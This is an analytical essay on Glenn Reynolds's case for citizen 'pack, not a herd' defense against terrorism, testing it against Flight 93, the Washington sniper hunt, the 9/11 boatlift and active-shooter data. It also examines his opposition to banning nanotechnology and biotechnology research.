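# Glenn Reynolds on citizen defense against attackers empowered by technology

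## What did Glenn Reynolds argue after September 11?

Glenn Harlan Reynolds is a law professor at the University of Tennessee and the founder of Instapundit, one of the first political blogs with a mass readership. He started it in August 2001 as an experiment alongside his class on Internet law. Its audience grew quickly after the attacks of September 11, and by early 2004 it had a reputation as the most visited blog in the world. He also wrote a column for Tech Central Station, an online magazine about technology and markets later renamed TCS Daily. According to Blogs.Harvard's *Instajournalism* (2003), he thought "techno-libertarian" described him better than "conservative".

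His argument about terrorism starts from the observation that technologies which give ordinary people new powers give terrorists the same powers. His answer was to rely more on the ordinary people. He wanted a public that acts together against a threat instead of waiting for officials to protect it, and his slogan for such a public was "a pack, not a herd". A more neutral name for the arrangement is distributed defense: protection in which many independent people detect, resist and repair, without needing orders from a center. Reynolds spread the case over several columns, a book and a book review. Put together, it runs in five steps:

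1. Technology raises the harm that a few people can do (*An Army of Davids*, 2006, and his 2007 review of John Robb's *Brave New War*).
2. Modern societies depend on networks with critical points, and the loss of one such point spreads (the 2007 review).
3. Terrorists adapt faster than bureaucracies do (the book and the review).
4. Citizens are present everywhere and can adapt as fast as terrorists (a 2002 column on the Washington sniper case, and the book).
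5. Policy should therefore inform and equip citizens (the 2002 column, another column on personal preparedness, and the book).

### From one rifleman to a failing network

Reynolds described the danger most fully in his 2007 City Journal review of *Brave New War* by Robb, a former US Air Force officer who writes about terrorism and guerrilla warfare. Reynolds called the book a mirror image of his own *An Army of Davids*. He had mostly celebrated what technology does for "the little guy", while Robb focused on what it does for people with bad intentions.

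Reynolds wrote that serious mayhem once took a crowd, such as a Roman legion or at least a century, a unit of up to a hundred men. Now one man with an AK-47 could probably match a hundred legionaries, and modern explosives make an individual more dangerous still. The comparison is loose, since a lone gunman can kill like a century but cannot garrison a province, though the trend is hard to dispute. Robb goes much further, forecasting a day when an individual may declare war on the world and win. Writers on security use the term "super-empowered individual" for a person or small group whom technology enables to do harm that once took an army or a state. Reynolds paired the forecast with a passage from *Rainbows End*, a Vernor Vinge novel set in 2025, in which world-killing weapons are coming within reach of "anyone having a bad hair day". He named biotechnology and nanotechnology among the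 trends pushing in that direction.

For the present, though, he agreed with Robb that attackers get most of their leverage from the target. Electricity, telecommunications, transport and food all pass through a limited number of critical nodes. Just-in-time inventory saves money, but it lets a short break in deliveries stop production. Deregulated telephone companies cut costs by concentrating traffic on a few high-capacity trunks, so disabling the hubs brings down the system. Tight budgets reduce spare capacity and repair crews. These systems can also fail without a terrorist attack. Reynolds listed failures from 2003 alone: the SARS epidemic, the Northeast blackout (40 million Americans without power, by his figure), a Memphis outage that lasted weeks for some customers, and a broken pipeline that left Phoenix desperately short of fuel.

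He still thought that Robb might be overstating the prospects for devastating damage. Air forces have tried for nearly a century to paralyze an enemy by destroying key points, and it has always been harder than they expected, because the other side reroutes and repairs. This matters for the rest of his case because it gives a reason why a society can be easy to hurt but hard to bring down. He also recalled the hysteria over Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium.

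### Why he turned to citizens

Reynolds had already argued for involving citizens in his autumn 2002 column on the sniper attacks around Washington. Brian Micklethwait quoted its main passages in *Glenn Reynolds on the public safety calculation debate*, a post on the libertarian group blog Samizdata. Police had caught the two suspects after a description of their car leaked to the public and a motorist spotted it. Officials had been scolding the press for reporting such information because they feared "vigilantes". Reynolds thought they should have been working out how to use "the vast resources that a mobilized public can command". He recommended promoting "fast-moving, dispersed responses" instead of creating more bureaucracies, even if this "reduces the career satisfaction of shepherds".

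In the fifth chapter of *An Army of Davids*, which takes the slogan as its title, Reynolds sharply contrasted civilians with officials in responding to terrorism. On September 11, the passengers of United Flight 93 learned by phone about the other planes and turned on their hijackers, all within 109 minutes. Reynolds concluded, "Against bureaucracies, terrorists had the advantage. Against civilians, they did not," a passage quoted in Government Executive's *Beating Up Government* (2006). His 2007 review gives a reason for this. Terrorism moves fast, has no fixed location and draws on the varying talents of many enthusiastic participants. He thought a successful defense would probably have to draw on similarly varied talents, which professional security agencies generally resist doing.

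Besides reacting during an attack, agencies adapt over months and years by investigating, infiltrating and changing the rules. Reynolds's evidence comes from 109 minutes of one morning, so it can't show who adapts better over those longer periods. It supports a narrower version of the third step, which is that people caught in an unfamiliar kind of attack may work out what is happening before any agency can.

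Reynolds's case for relying on citizens rests partly on the fact that they are already at the scene. He was still making this point in *Popular Mechanics* after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010. Outside help may take a long time to arrive, he wrote in a passage that Shareable reprinted, "but one person is sure to be there: you". He also thought that citizens know more than officials give them credit for. In a phrase quoted in the Publishers Weekly review of *An Army of Davids*, he wrote that the people of a rich and free society develop "a wide range of skills" on their own, more than any agency could afford to keep on its payroll.

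John Walker, a programmer who co-founded the software company Autodesk, drew out the book's point about numbers in his review for Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2006). He described technology as morally neutral, letting good people do more good and bad people do more harm. But because good people are the large majority, he argued, a public that behaves as a pack can work as a "societal immune system" against the few. Walker expected this to work far better than repression from above, and better than relinquishment, which means giving up research into technologies that people judge too dangerous.

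Much of the argument depends on this appeal to numbers, which holds only where many small efforts add up or where one alert person in the right place can interrupt an attack. The size of the friendly majority matters much less if a single attacker needs to succeed only once, out of sight of any bystander.

Reynolds addressed some of his advice to individuals, including a column on personal preparedness. Eve Tushnet, a writer and blogger, discussed the column in Patheos' *AND DON'T FORGET TO DUCK* and summed it up as advice on becoming more of a pack animal and less of a herd animal in emergencies that might involve a mugger or a terrorist. She thought readers could work out most of it for themselves, but she valued the reminder. She took it seriously because she thought the likely targets of modern attacks (stock markets, telephone systems, dams, power grids) were mostly civilian, so civilians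 might as well be defenders too.

In the book he also pointed to official programs that moved in the direction he favored. The Coast Guard had set up America's Waterway Watch, which encourages boaters and maritime workers to look out for terrorist threats. The Air Force's Eagle Eyes program trained people in and around its bases to recognize and report suspicious conduct. The Department of Homeland Security had helped to organize a similar program for truckers, and NASA had recruited amateur astronomers to watch for dangerous asteroids. *Government Executive*, a magazine for federal managers, used this list to challenge Reynolds's claim that the authorities see ordinary people as sheep and themselves as shepherds, since his own examples showed the authorities asking ordinary people for help. This is a good objection to his rhetoric, but it does less damage to his argument, because all of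 these programs ask citizens to watch and report and leave officials to decide what happens next, whereas the passengers of Flight 93 decided for themselves.

### Three proposals under one slogan

Reynolds used the phrase "a pack, not a herd" for three proposals without distinguishing between them: that citizens should report threats, that they should resist attackers, and that societies should build systems able to recover. Each proposal requires government to do something different, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

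Reporting is the most modest. It spreads the watching among many people but not the response, since someone still has to collect the reports, discard the useless ones and send the police. It also depends on officials telling the public what to look for, which was the 2002 column's practical demand. Commenters under Micklethwait's post saw that no system for this existed. One proposed "coordination blogs", where investigators could exchange information with people who had noticed some small detail of a crime, and granted that the necessary model of information sharing "remains to be invented".

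Resistance needs no such machinery. Besides Flight 93, Reynolds cited "white hat" hackers, who use their skills at breaking into computers to protect people. They were pursuing jihadist websites with little or no cooperation from the authorities. Such hackers can act quickly because they need no permission, but nobody checks their beliefs first, so their errors can harm other people. Dale Amon acknowledged this danger in *How to fight back*, written for Samizdata while the Washington snipers were still at large. He urged readers in states that allowed it to train with a handgun and carry it concealed, and he accepted that five or ten million nervous armed people would cause mistakes and accidents. Reynolds's column did not include this advice, but any program of resistance has to account for errors of that kind.

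Reynolds agreed with Robb most firmly about resilience, the capacity of a system to keep working through an unexpected shock and to recover from it. Robb criticized the opposite, which he called brittle security, where a hard outer shell has nothing behind it to stop an attacker who breaks through. Reynolds thought this criticism was right, and he wanted designers to aim for more than low cost and robustness against ordinary trouble.

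Households and neighbors can do some of this work. In the Haiti article, Reynolds recommended storing food, water and basic tools. He noted that many Haitians could not afford the two weeks of food that experts advised, while Americans generally could. In *A PACK, NOT A HERD*, an Instapundit post at PJ Media, he quoted with approval a column by the journalist Jonathan Rauch on volunteer networks. Rauch's examples included a Maryland county where an organizer was forming hundreds of retired doctors, nurses and other health workers into a medical reserve for the first 72 hours of a disaster, before state and national help could arrive. Rauch thought America's "countless nodes of activity and authority" made it somewhat more vulnerable than the Soviet Union had been, but far more robust.

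But the networks in Reynolds's second step belong to utilities, carriers and shippers, and alert citizens cannot add spare capacity to a power grid. His best example of resilience was a centralized network. He wrote that Ma Bell, the old American telephone monopoly, offered fewer services at higher prices but had a much more robust network than the ones that replaced it. He cited Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* for the observation that it was tougher than most military networks. On this account, a single large firm maintained the redundancy, and its deregulated successors cut it to save money. Decentralizing a network can evidently make it less resilient, and anyone who wants the resilience may have to pay for it through regulation, subsidy or higher bills. Reynolds did not discuss what this means for a techno-libertarian.

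Reynolds liked Robb's diagnosis more than his remedies. Robb favored local farming, walking to work, and solar and wind power, which are close to the user and harder to disrupt. Reynolds observed that a critic might say switching to such technologies now would cause more disruption than terrorists are likely to manage. He also complained that the book gave readers who accepted its message little help in deciding where to start, and he worried that a frightened policymaker would put it down and think about something more pleasant. Reynolds's own suggestions in the review are not much more specific. He pointed to academic research on disasters, including Kathleen Tierney's, and found it "plausible" that security should integrate ordinary people's talents and powers of observation.

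### Other readings of the same morning

Other writers had drawn a similar lesson from September 11. Eric Raymond, a programmer and prominent advocate of open-source software, sent a statement to several news organizations within hours of the attacks. He wrote in *Decentralism against terrorism* that "distributed problems require distributed solutions." He argued that identity checks, metal detectors, X-ray machines and electronic surveillance had stopped none of the four teams of hijackers. He wanted every citizen to take responsibility for defense and cited Israel as a model, where he said the state encourages civilians to carry concealed weapons and shoot back. Part of his evidence was that no one had reported airport security stopping other teams that day. This is weak evidence, because attackers deterred by the checks would not have appeared in any report.

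Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, made a much more careful argument from the same contrast in a 2002 essay for *Boston Review*. She compared Flight 93 with American Flight 77, which hit the Pentagon. The military had 55 minutes in which it could suspect that Flight 77 had been hijacked, and 20 in which it could be certain, but it failed to stop the plane. The passengers of Flight 93 needed about 23 minutes to gather information, deliberate, vote and act. Scarry argued that they were better placed to act because they could see the threat directly, checked the news with several independent people by phone, and were risking their own lives. From the last point she argued that even a fighter pilot who arrives in time has no authority to kill 200 fellow citizens without their consent, a claim absent from Reynolds's argument about speed.

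Scarry's conclusions were very different from Raymond's. She wanted Congress to recover its power to authorize war. In the long run, she wanted the United States to give up nuclear weapons, which leave the decision to one person, even if that meant a military draft. From the same morning, Raymond argued for armed citizens, Scarry for nuclear disarmament, and Reynolds against new bureaucracies. One flight cannot decide among them. Scarry anticipated the complaint that nobody should generalize from a single day, and answered that one day is what the country has. That is a fair reason to reopen the question of who defends whom, but it gives much less support to any particular answer.

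Micklethwait extended Reynolds's argument the furthest. The title of his Samizdata post alludes to the socialist calculation debate, in which Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners cannot do what prices do in a market. Micklethwait suggested that catching criminals, like running an economy, may go better without a central plan. A "free market in public safety" would involve waste and duplication, but so does the market in electric kettles, and good kettles are easy to find. The analogy is weak where the argument most depends on it, because a bad kettle disappoints its buyer, who can choose another brand, whereas a bad manhunt harms a stranger who had no choice in the matter. In the passages Micklethwait quoted, Reynolds also asks the police to make use of the public and does not call for them to withdraw.

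Reynolds believed that states remained powerful. In 2006 he debated the Internet's effect on governments in *Slate* with Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, two law professors who had just published a book on the subject, *Who Controls the Internet?* He wrote that the Internet has empowered individuals, but "I don't think that makes nation-states obsolete, or impotent"; P2P Foundation's *Army of Davids* reprints the passage. As evidence, he noted that lawsuits had finished off the file-sharing service Napster and that Chinese dissidents who had organized online were in jail. But he also held that Chinese bloggers had got around their government's information quarantine on SARS, and that bloggers had helped to coordinate the Orange Revolution in Ukraine. In a 2007 law-review essay, *Does Power Grow out of the Barrel of a Modem?*, he gave "The guys with guns" as his short answer to the question in Goldsmith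 and Wu's title.

Reynolds's comment on Rauch's column reflects the same view of the state. Rauch had praised the volunteers and their churches, charities and clubs for making the country robust. Reynolds agreed in one word, then added, "But we need to go on the offensive." An offensive against Al Qaeda was a job for armies and intelligence services, and he expected governments to carry it out.

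## Do his examples show that ordinary citizens can stop attackers?

Reynolds bases his case on a few events, and Flight 93 matters more than all the others combined. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reconstructed the flight from cockpit recordings, radar and phone calls. The table combines the Commission's times with those in the National Park Service's *September 11, 2001 Timeline*.

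| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:14 | Hijackers seize American Flight 11, the first of the four planes |
| 8:42 | United Flight 93 leaves Newark, more than 25 minutes late |
| 8:46 and 9:03 | Flights 11 and 175 hit the World Trade Center |
| 9:24 | A United dispatcher's warning reaches Flight 93's cockpit |
| 9:28 | Hijackers attack the cockpit |
| 9:37 | Passengers begin phoning home and learn about New York |
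| 9:57 | Passengers and crew start their assault |
| 10:03 | The plane crashes near Shanksville, Pennsylvania |
| 10:31 | The military's air defense command relays permission to shoot down airliners |

### What the 109 minutes measure

In *See something?* (2015), a column for USA Today, Reynolds quoted Brad Todd, who wrote days after the September 11 attacks that the passengers on Flight 93 "had 109 minutes to come up with a counteraction." They had far less time than that. Their flight was routine for its first 46 minutes, and they knew nothing about New York until the calls began, about 20 minutes before their assault. The 109 minutes run from the seizure of the first plane to the crash of the last, which is how long the hijackers' new tactic lasted before anyone aboard a plane defeated it.

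The phone calls mattered because they changed what the passengers expected to happen if they obeyed. The hijackers claimed to have a bomb and told the passengers to stay seated. That was sensible advice in the kind of hijacking people knew about, where the plane would land and somebody would negotiate. Norman Vasu and Tom Quiggin, in RSIS's *People Power in the War on Terrorism* (2006), argued that the passengers worked out from the calls that this was a suicide attack. Once they believed that, even a desperate assault offered better odds than obeying. The National Park Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* counts 37 calls by 13 people, and the Commission found that at least five of the calls passed on news of the World Trade Center. The passengers then voted on whether to attack the hijackers.

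People on the other planes were no less willing to fight. A passenger on Flight 175 told his mother that they were thinking of storming the cockpit, but that plane crashed about 20 minutes after its hijacking began. On Flight 77, Barbara Olson learned of the two earlier crashes from her husband at most about 20 minutes before impact, and then the line went dead. Flight 93 took off late, and its hijackers waited 46 minutes to act, while the other teams had acted within 30. It also had four hijackers instead of five. The Commission thought the missing hijacker was probably a man whom a suspicious immigration inspector in Orlando had refused entry a month earlier, so the inspector had probably improved the passengers' odds.

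Other officials did badly, much as Reynolds would expect. At 9:07 controllers in Boston asked the Federal Aviation Administration's command center to have airborne planes tighten cockpit security, and the Commission found no evidence that the center did so. The warning that reached Flight 93 came from one airline dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, who acted on his own initiative. The captain asked him to confirm it, and the hijackers attacked two minutes later. But Government Executive replied to Reynolds that a planeload of bureaucrats would have made the same decision as the passengers. This seems right, because the passengers' advantage came from where they were and what they had just learned, rather than from being civilians.

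The passengers on United 93 kept the plane from reaching its target, but all 33 of them and the seven crew died. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the hijackers crashed the plane because they judged the passengers to be seconds from overcoming them. Washington was about 20 minutes away, so without the revolt the plane would have arrived at around 10:23. Permission to shoot went out eight minutes after that, and the commander who received it did not pass it to his pilots, so it is hard to name anything else that would have stopped the plane. The Capitol and the White House had begun to evacuate at 9:45, which would have reduced the deaths there.

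There is also some evidence that the public learned the lesson faster than the government did. In 2006 *Failing to Learn the Lessons of United 93*, a post on the law blog the Volokh Conspiracy, drew attention to Department of Agriculture hijacking guidelines that still told employees to stay calm, comply and "not challenge the hijackers physically or verbally." The post predicted that many passengers would resist hijackers regardless of their instructions. One department's guidelines are weak evidence about the whole government, but they bear on longer-term adaptation, which the morning of September 11 could not test.

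### The leaked license plate

In October 2002 John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo killed ten people in the Washington area and wounded three, by Washingtonian's count. They fired from long range and left no eyewitnesses. In its study of the case, the Police Executive Research Forum put the number of investigators at more than a thousand.

For most of those three weeks the public was watching for the wrong vehicle. Early witnesses had mentioned both a white box truck and a dark sedan. Blackman and Kopel write in *Targeting Liberties* that the police concentrated on the truck and withheld a witness's account of a dark Chevrolet Caprice leaving one of the scenes with its lights off. They are very hostile to Charles Moose, the county police chief who ran the hunt, but they also report that a tip from the public misled the police. Investigators spent days collecting the wrong rifles because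 a false witness said that the killer used a Kalashnikov.

The breakthrough came from the snipers themselves, who phoned the police and boasted of a murder in Montgomery, Alabama. That led investigators to Malvo, whose arrest record mentioned Muhammad. According to the FBI, an agent from Tacoma recognized Muhammad's name from a tip that someone had phoned in to his office. The tip had been no use until investigators had something to connect it with. On October 22 a search of official records turned up Muhammad's blue Caprice and its New Jersey plate.

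Moose announced a warrant for Muhammad late the next day but did not mention the car. He later told WTOP he feared that the killers were listening and would get rid of it (*The futile search for a white van in shootings*, 2012). The task force had argued over withholding this information, and someone in law enforcement leaked the plate, according to WTOP's *Without Warning*. Within hours a motorist at a rest stop off Interstate 70 called 911 to report the car. WTOP's 2012 article describes him as a refrigerator repairman, while the American Journalism Review describes him as a truck driver who had heard the description on the radio. In the column that Samizdata quoted, Reynolds wrote that the man also blocked the exit with his own vehicle. A state police lieutenant had the highway closed, and officers arrested both men as they slept in the car.

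Reynolds was right that publishing the plate worked quickly. But Moose's worry was reasonable, because if the two men had been awake with the radio on, they might have driven off and changed plates. One good outcome doesn't show how often publishing a plate would work. In this case, investigators found out which car to look for, and the public supplied far more people to look for it than any police force has.

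In the hunt for the Boston Marathon bombers in April 2013, ordinary people were good at spotting a man whom investigators had already identified, but dangerous when they tried to identify suspects themselves. Users of the discussion site Reddit combed through photographs of the scene and accused several innocent people. One was a missing university student, who turned out to be dead and to have had no connection with the bombing. His family faced the accusations while they were still searching for him, and Reddit's management later apologized. The FBI meanwhile published pictures of the two real suspects. After a day-long search of Watertown had failed to find the surviving bomber, a resident noticed that something was wrong with the boat in his yard, looked inside and called the police.

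### Who ran the boatlift?

On September 11, boats carried roughly half a million people off Manhattan after the authorities closed the bridges, tunnels and trains. In *An Army of Davids*, Reynolds presented this as the work of ferry operators, commercial boats and pleasure craft acting on their own for four days before federal authorities took over. Government Executive checked his source, an article in *Professional Mariner*, and found that the Coast Guard was already in "crisis mode" when the second plane hit. By 10:45 a.m. it had a floating command center on the pilot boat *New York*. Government Executive also pointed out that some of the people improvising on the waterfront were federal officials, including a Coast Guard officer who helped coordinate the evacuation at Pier 11.

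Both accounts are incomplete. Kieran Mulvaney, writing for History.com, also puts the Coast Guard's radio call for "all available boats" at 10:45, but notes that a spontaneous flotilla had already been working for close to two hours. gCaptain's *Catastrophe In The Heart Of The Sea* credits the Coast Guard with the good judgment to leave the boats alone and ask for more of them. So it is wrong to say that citizens worked unaided for four days, but a headline such as USNI News' *Coast Guard Led 9-11 Water Evacuation Was ‘Bigger Than Dunkirk’* overstates the Coast Guard's role.

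The best evidence comes from James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, disaster researchers who reached New York on September 13 and spent two months interviewing people. In *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk* (University of Delaware, 2016), they describe the evacuation as unplanned and remarkably effective. Word spread informally at first, then by Coast Guard broadcast. Crews spray-painted destinations such as "Hoboken" on signs, and boats carried firefighters and supplies on the return trip. Wachtendorf said in another University of Delaware interview that the Coast Guard helped coordinate, but the captains mostly arranged things among themselves, by radio or by voice.

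This is closer to Reynolds's view than to his critic's. But Kendra attributed the success to how well the mariners knew each other, the harbor and their vessels. Though civilians, they were professionals doing a version of their daily work.

Kathleen Tierney, who led the research team that Kendra and Wachtendorf belonged to, studied the city's overall response in SSRC's *Strength of a City*. The people in the towers largely organized their own escape, with almost no panic. They had also learned from the 1993 bombing of the same buildings, and planning and training since then had helped them. The city's agencies kept working even though its emergency operations center was lost that day. Volunteers brought badly needed help, but also large amounts of useless donated goods that had to be stored. Tierney's main conclusion is that planned and improvised action blend in a disaster. Like Reynolds,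 who complains about new bureaucracies, she warned against handing future emergencies to military or command-and-control structures. However, she wanted to keep the existing emergency system and bring volunteers into it.

The volunteer programs that Reynolds and Jonathan Rauch praised worked alongside the government. Federal agencies ran or helped to organize the watch programs, and the Maryland medical reserve in the column that PJ Media quoted was a stopgap until official help arrived. These programs show that people will volunteer, but Reynolds gave no results from them, and the volunteers in boats and in the medical reserve were not stopping attackers. The programs are evidence for resilience, one of the three proposals that he conflated under his slogan.

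### From the French train to the FBI's figures

Reynolds returned to the subject of resistance in the 2015 column, after passengers overpowered a gunman on a train from Amsterdam to Paris. Spencer Stone, an American airman, ran at the man and seized him by the neck. His friends Alek Skarlatos, a National Guardsman, and Anthony Sadler, a student, joined in, and Skarlatos took the handgun and the assault rifle from the gunman. The attacker slashed Stone with a box cutter and nearly severed his thumb. Chris Norman, a British businessman, first thought of hiding but went to help because he saw the Americans fighting. Reynolds concluded that courage is as contagious as fear. He noted that the authorities had flagged the gunman as a possible jihadist but had not stopped him, whereas the passengers were already at the scene.

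Two of the three friends were in the armed forces, so this is also a weaker test of what untrained people can do. And a columnist is likely to write about an attack that somebody stopped. Two attacks in 2025 give a more mixed picture. In June a gunman opened fire outside a church in Wayne, Michigan. A parishioner hit him with a pickup truck, and members of the church's security team shot him dead before he could kill anyone. In December two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Ahmed al-Ahmed, a shopkeeper, crept up on one of them, wrenched his gun away, and survived being shot. He very likely saved lives, but the attackers killed 15 people, including a couple who had tried to disarm one of the gunmen at the start.

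FBI counts of "active shooter" incidents help show how typical the successes are. In these incidents, someone kills or tries to kill people in a public place; the FBI leaves out gang violence and shootings tied to other crimes. It listed 34 for 2025, up from 24 in 2024 but below the five-year average of 43, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026), a summary by a security network for water utilities. In 2016 and 2017, citizens, armed or unarmed, thwarted eight of 50, according to TheBlaze's *FBI says citizens — armed and unarmed — thwarted eight active shooter situations* (2018). For 2014 to 2021, the FBI credited armed citizens with stopping 11 of 252, or 4.4%.

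Gun-rights advocates dispute that last figure. JPFO's *Why Won't the FBI Correct Its Flawed Data* (2025), an article on a gun-rights group's site, cites a count by its author's own organization of 281 incidents in the same years, 41 of them (14.6%) stopped by armed citizens. That list has 29 more incidents than the FBI's and 30 more successful interventions, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the dispute is largely about which events to include. An attack stopped early may cause few casualties and get little news coverage, so an official list could well miss it. The FBI's list has other kinds of omissions too. David Riedman's *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report* found that the FBI left out that year's worst school shooting, at the Annunciation School in Minneapolis.

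Even if the higher count is right, armed citizens stopped only about one attack in seven. Neither count includes people who tried and failed, so neither shows how often people who intervene succeed. The 2025 report adds a section on attacks that people probably prevented by telling the authorities about something they had noticed. About 68% of the year's incidents involved planning and preparation, which colleagues and relatives could notice.

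### Schneier's alternative

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and persistent critic of wasteful security measures, took a different view in *Lessons from Mumbai*, written after gunmen attacked the city in November 2008. He did agree with Reynolds about much of what governments had bought since 2001. Photo ID checks, bag screening and limits on liquids each guard against a particular tactic or target, and none would have made a difference in Mumbai. One hotel had put its guards and metal detector at the front, and the attackers came in at the back.

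But Schneier argued that armed men intent on killing many innocents will manage it, and that a last line of defense can't stop them. He wanted the money to go to "intelligence, investigation, and emergency response" rather than turning to the people on the scene. The authorities would then find attackers beforehand when possible and otherwise deal well with the aftermath. These measures help against any plot, including those nobody has imagined.

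His readers immediately argued about arming the public. One predicted that frightened civilians in a hotel would shoot at whatever scared them and hurt each other more than the terrorists. Another answered that armed Israelis respond effectively to attacks, and a third pointed out that Israelis have compulsory military training.

Schneier is too pessimistic about passengers as the last line of defense, as Flight 93 and the French train show. He is more convincing when he argues that most of the gains come from investigation, because an investigation that succeeds beforehand saves everyone, while a passenger can act only after the attack has started. The two approaches also overlap more than Reynolds's talk of shepherds implies, since investigators rely on tips and citizen reporting is one of the things Reynolds asked for.

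### When citizen defense works

The successes share four conditions: the attack is visible, there is time to act, an untrained person can do something useful, and a failure stays local.

For an attacker to be visible, people must understand what they are seeing. The passengers of Flight 93 could see their hijackers from the start, but they acted only after learning from phone calls what the hijackers intended. Around Washington, millions of frightened people watched for the snipers for three weeks but saw nothing that helped until they knew which car to look for.

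The passengers on Flight 175 had the same idea as those on Flight 93 but no time to carry it out. Reynolds's strongest point in favor of citizens is that they are already at the scene, which shortens the time they need to respond but doesn't eliminate it.

Almost anyone can read a license plate, call 911 or help to rush a cockpit. The other cases depended more on the skills of harbor captains, servicemen and a church security team. Reynolds would answer that a free society has many such people. It does, but someone with the right skills has to be present when an attack happens.

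The last condition covers both attacks that citizens fail to stop and mistakes they make. The accusations on Reddit reached a family far from the bombing. Citizens fail to stop most active shooters, but those shooters can harm only the people within their reach. A defense that stops one attack in seven is well worth having when the harm from the other six is limited in this way.

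## Does the argument hold for biological weapons and nanotechnology?

Harm from a contagious disease doesn't stay local, and the other conditions for citizen defense mostly fail too. Bystanders can't see the attack, they learn of it too late, and untrained people can do little about it. Benjamin Wittes, who studies law and security at the Brookings Institution, recounts in *Innovation's Darker Future* (2010) that followers of the Rajneesh cult spread salmonella in Oregon in 1984, and that investigators took a year to realize the outbreak was an attack. The paper opens with an imagined epidemic in which the attacker is dead and buried before the outbreak begins, so bystanders can't stop the attacker the way passengers can rush a hijacker.

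Reynolds wrote about biological weapons and nanotechnology before and after September 11, and in this work he relied much less on alert bystanders. He wanted faster research, moderate regulation and governments willing to act against abusers. He still distrusted central control, but here he was criticizing the proposal to ban research.

### The case against a ban

That proposal came from Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Nanotechnology here means building things atom by atom with molecular machines. In passages quoted by Reason magazine, Joy warned that individuals and small groups could misuse these technologies because doing so would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials.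 He proposed relinquishment, "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", and wanted verification on an unprecedented scale to enforce it.

Joy and Reynolds therefore agreed about super-empowered individuals but disagreed about what to do. Reynolds replied in July 2000 with *Wait a Nano-Second…* (Reynolds and Kopel, 2000), written with Dave Kopel of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank. They took their evidence from Ed Regis's history of biological warfare. Reynolds and Kopel wrote that both superpowers gave biological weapons low priority before the 1972 convention outlawed them. Afterwards, the Soviet Union expected the Americans to comply, which meant cheating could bring a decisive advantage. It set up an organization called Biopreparat and turned smallpox into a weapon. Reynolds and Kopel thought a ban on nanotechnology would tempt outlaws in the same way, and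 that small budgets and inconspicuous laboratories would make the work easy to hide.

The Soviet case is good evidence that a state may exploit other states' compliance, but poor evidence about small groups, because Biopreparat was a large government program. The 1972 convention also had no inspection system, so its failure is only weak evidence that the verification Joy asked for would fail.

Reynolds and Kopel ended more hopefully. Nobody had ever used the weapons described in Regis's history, and they agreed with him that politics and culture had mattered more than technology, writing that "Character and culture remain decisive." In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax to American targets, killing five people and injuring 17. The prime suspect, Bruce Ivins, worked in biodefense and killed himself in 2008, though Wittes notes that doubts about the case remain. Restraint among governments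 is some comfort, but it does not prevent an attack by one person with access to a laboratory.

Reynolds made a fuller case against prohibition in a law journal. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, identified four problems:

- **Definition.** A narrow ban would allow research that stops just short of the forbidden device, while a broad one would catch chipmaking and much of biotechnology.
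- **Concealment.** Researchers mainly needed computers and microscopes that laboratories often built for themselves, so inspectors would have nothing distinctive to look for.
- **Bureaucracy.** Officials would have to approve any work near the boundary in advance, which would slow legitimate research without stopping the illicit kind.
- **Perfection.** A ban that stopped 99.999% of research could leave a few rogue states with a monopoly, and everyone else without countermeasures.

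He illustrated the difficulty with K. Eric Drexler, the field's best-known pioneer, who at first kept quiet about nanotechnology because he feared its dangers. Drexler then realized others could think of it too, and later discovered that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier.

The perfection problem is serious if the danger is a monopoly held by a hostile state, but much less so if any one of thousands of small groups might cause a disaster. A ban that stopped nearly all of those groups would remove most of the risk, so Reynolds's claim that a near-perfect ban would do about as much harm as no ban at all doesn't apply to the case that worried Joy. Reynolds's point about concealment applies better to nanotechnology than to biology. He himself wrote that investigators hunting for a rogue biotechnology laboratory could look for unusual organisms and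 nutrients.

Reynolds was open to some restraint. He could imagine a moratorium on particular lines of work, like the one biologists observed in the early days of genetic engineering. He preferred modest regulation and strong civilian research to either a ban or keeping the field inside the military. He also discussed limits on access, export controls and professional ethics as possible tools.

### What was left for the public

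Two columns from December 2001 show how far Reynolds had moved from the remedy he drew from Flight 93. In the first, dated December 6, he wrote that the best defense against the abuse of nanotechnology combined reasonable regulation, governments willing to police abuses, and a world order that discouraged them. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and on whose board Reynolds sat, reprints the passage in *Finding a rational approach to nanotech opportunities and dangers*. He thought there were at least a couple of decades to prepare. Those decades have passed without the general-purpose molecular assemblers he had in mind, so biology is now the more pressing test of his argument.

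Three weeks later, in "Preventing Nanoterror Now", Reynolds again gave ordinary people a role. He proposed that technical experts, science fiction writers, terrorism specialists and people who had thought about nanotechnology's social effects meet to list the threats that might emerge. According to the Foresight Institute's *Brainstorming to prevent nanotech-based terrorism*, he also wanted suggestions from the general public. He wrote that "a nanogram of prevention is worth a kilogram of cure" and expected thousands of ideas, from which experts could pick the best.

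This scheme keeps his belief that useful talents are scattered through the population, but it uses them years before an attack instead of during one. Because experts would choose, it resembles citizen reporting more than resistance. Attackers could also read a public list, which is the drawback Moose feared in the sniper case.

By 2006 Reynolds was writing about biological weapons with more urgency. He warned, "We've never seen a technological revolution that somebody didn't try to weaponize." According to the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, his TCS Daily column was titled "Biowarfare and Bioterror: The Future Is Now" and was mostly a report on an article in *Technology Review*. In *Biowarfare & Bioterror*, a post on Foresight's site, Christine took from the column that terrorists could now use biotechnology fairly easily, and that an effective defense was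 at least a decade away even with an effort like the Manhattan Project.

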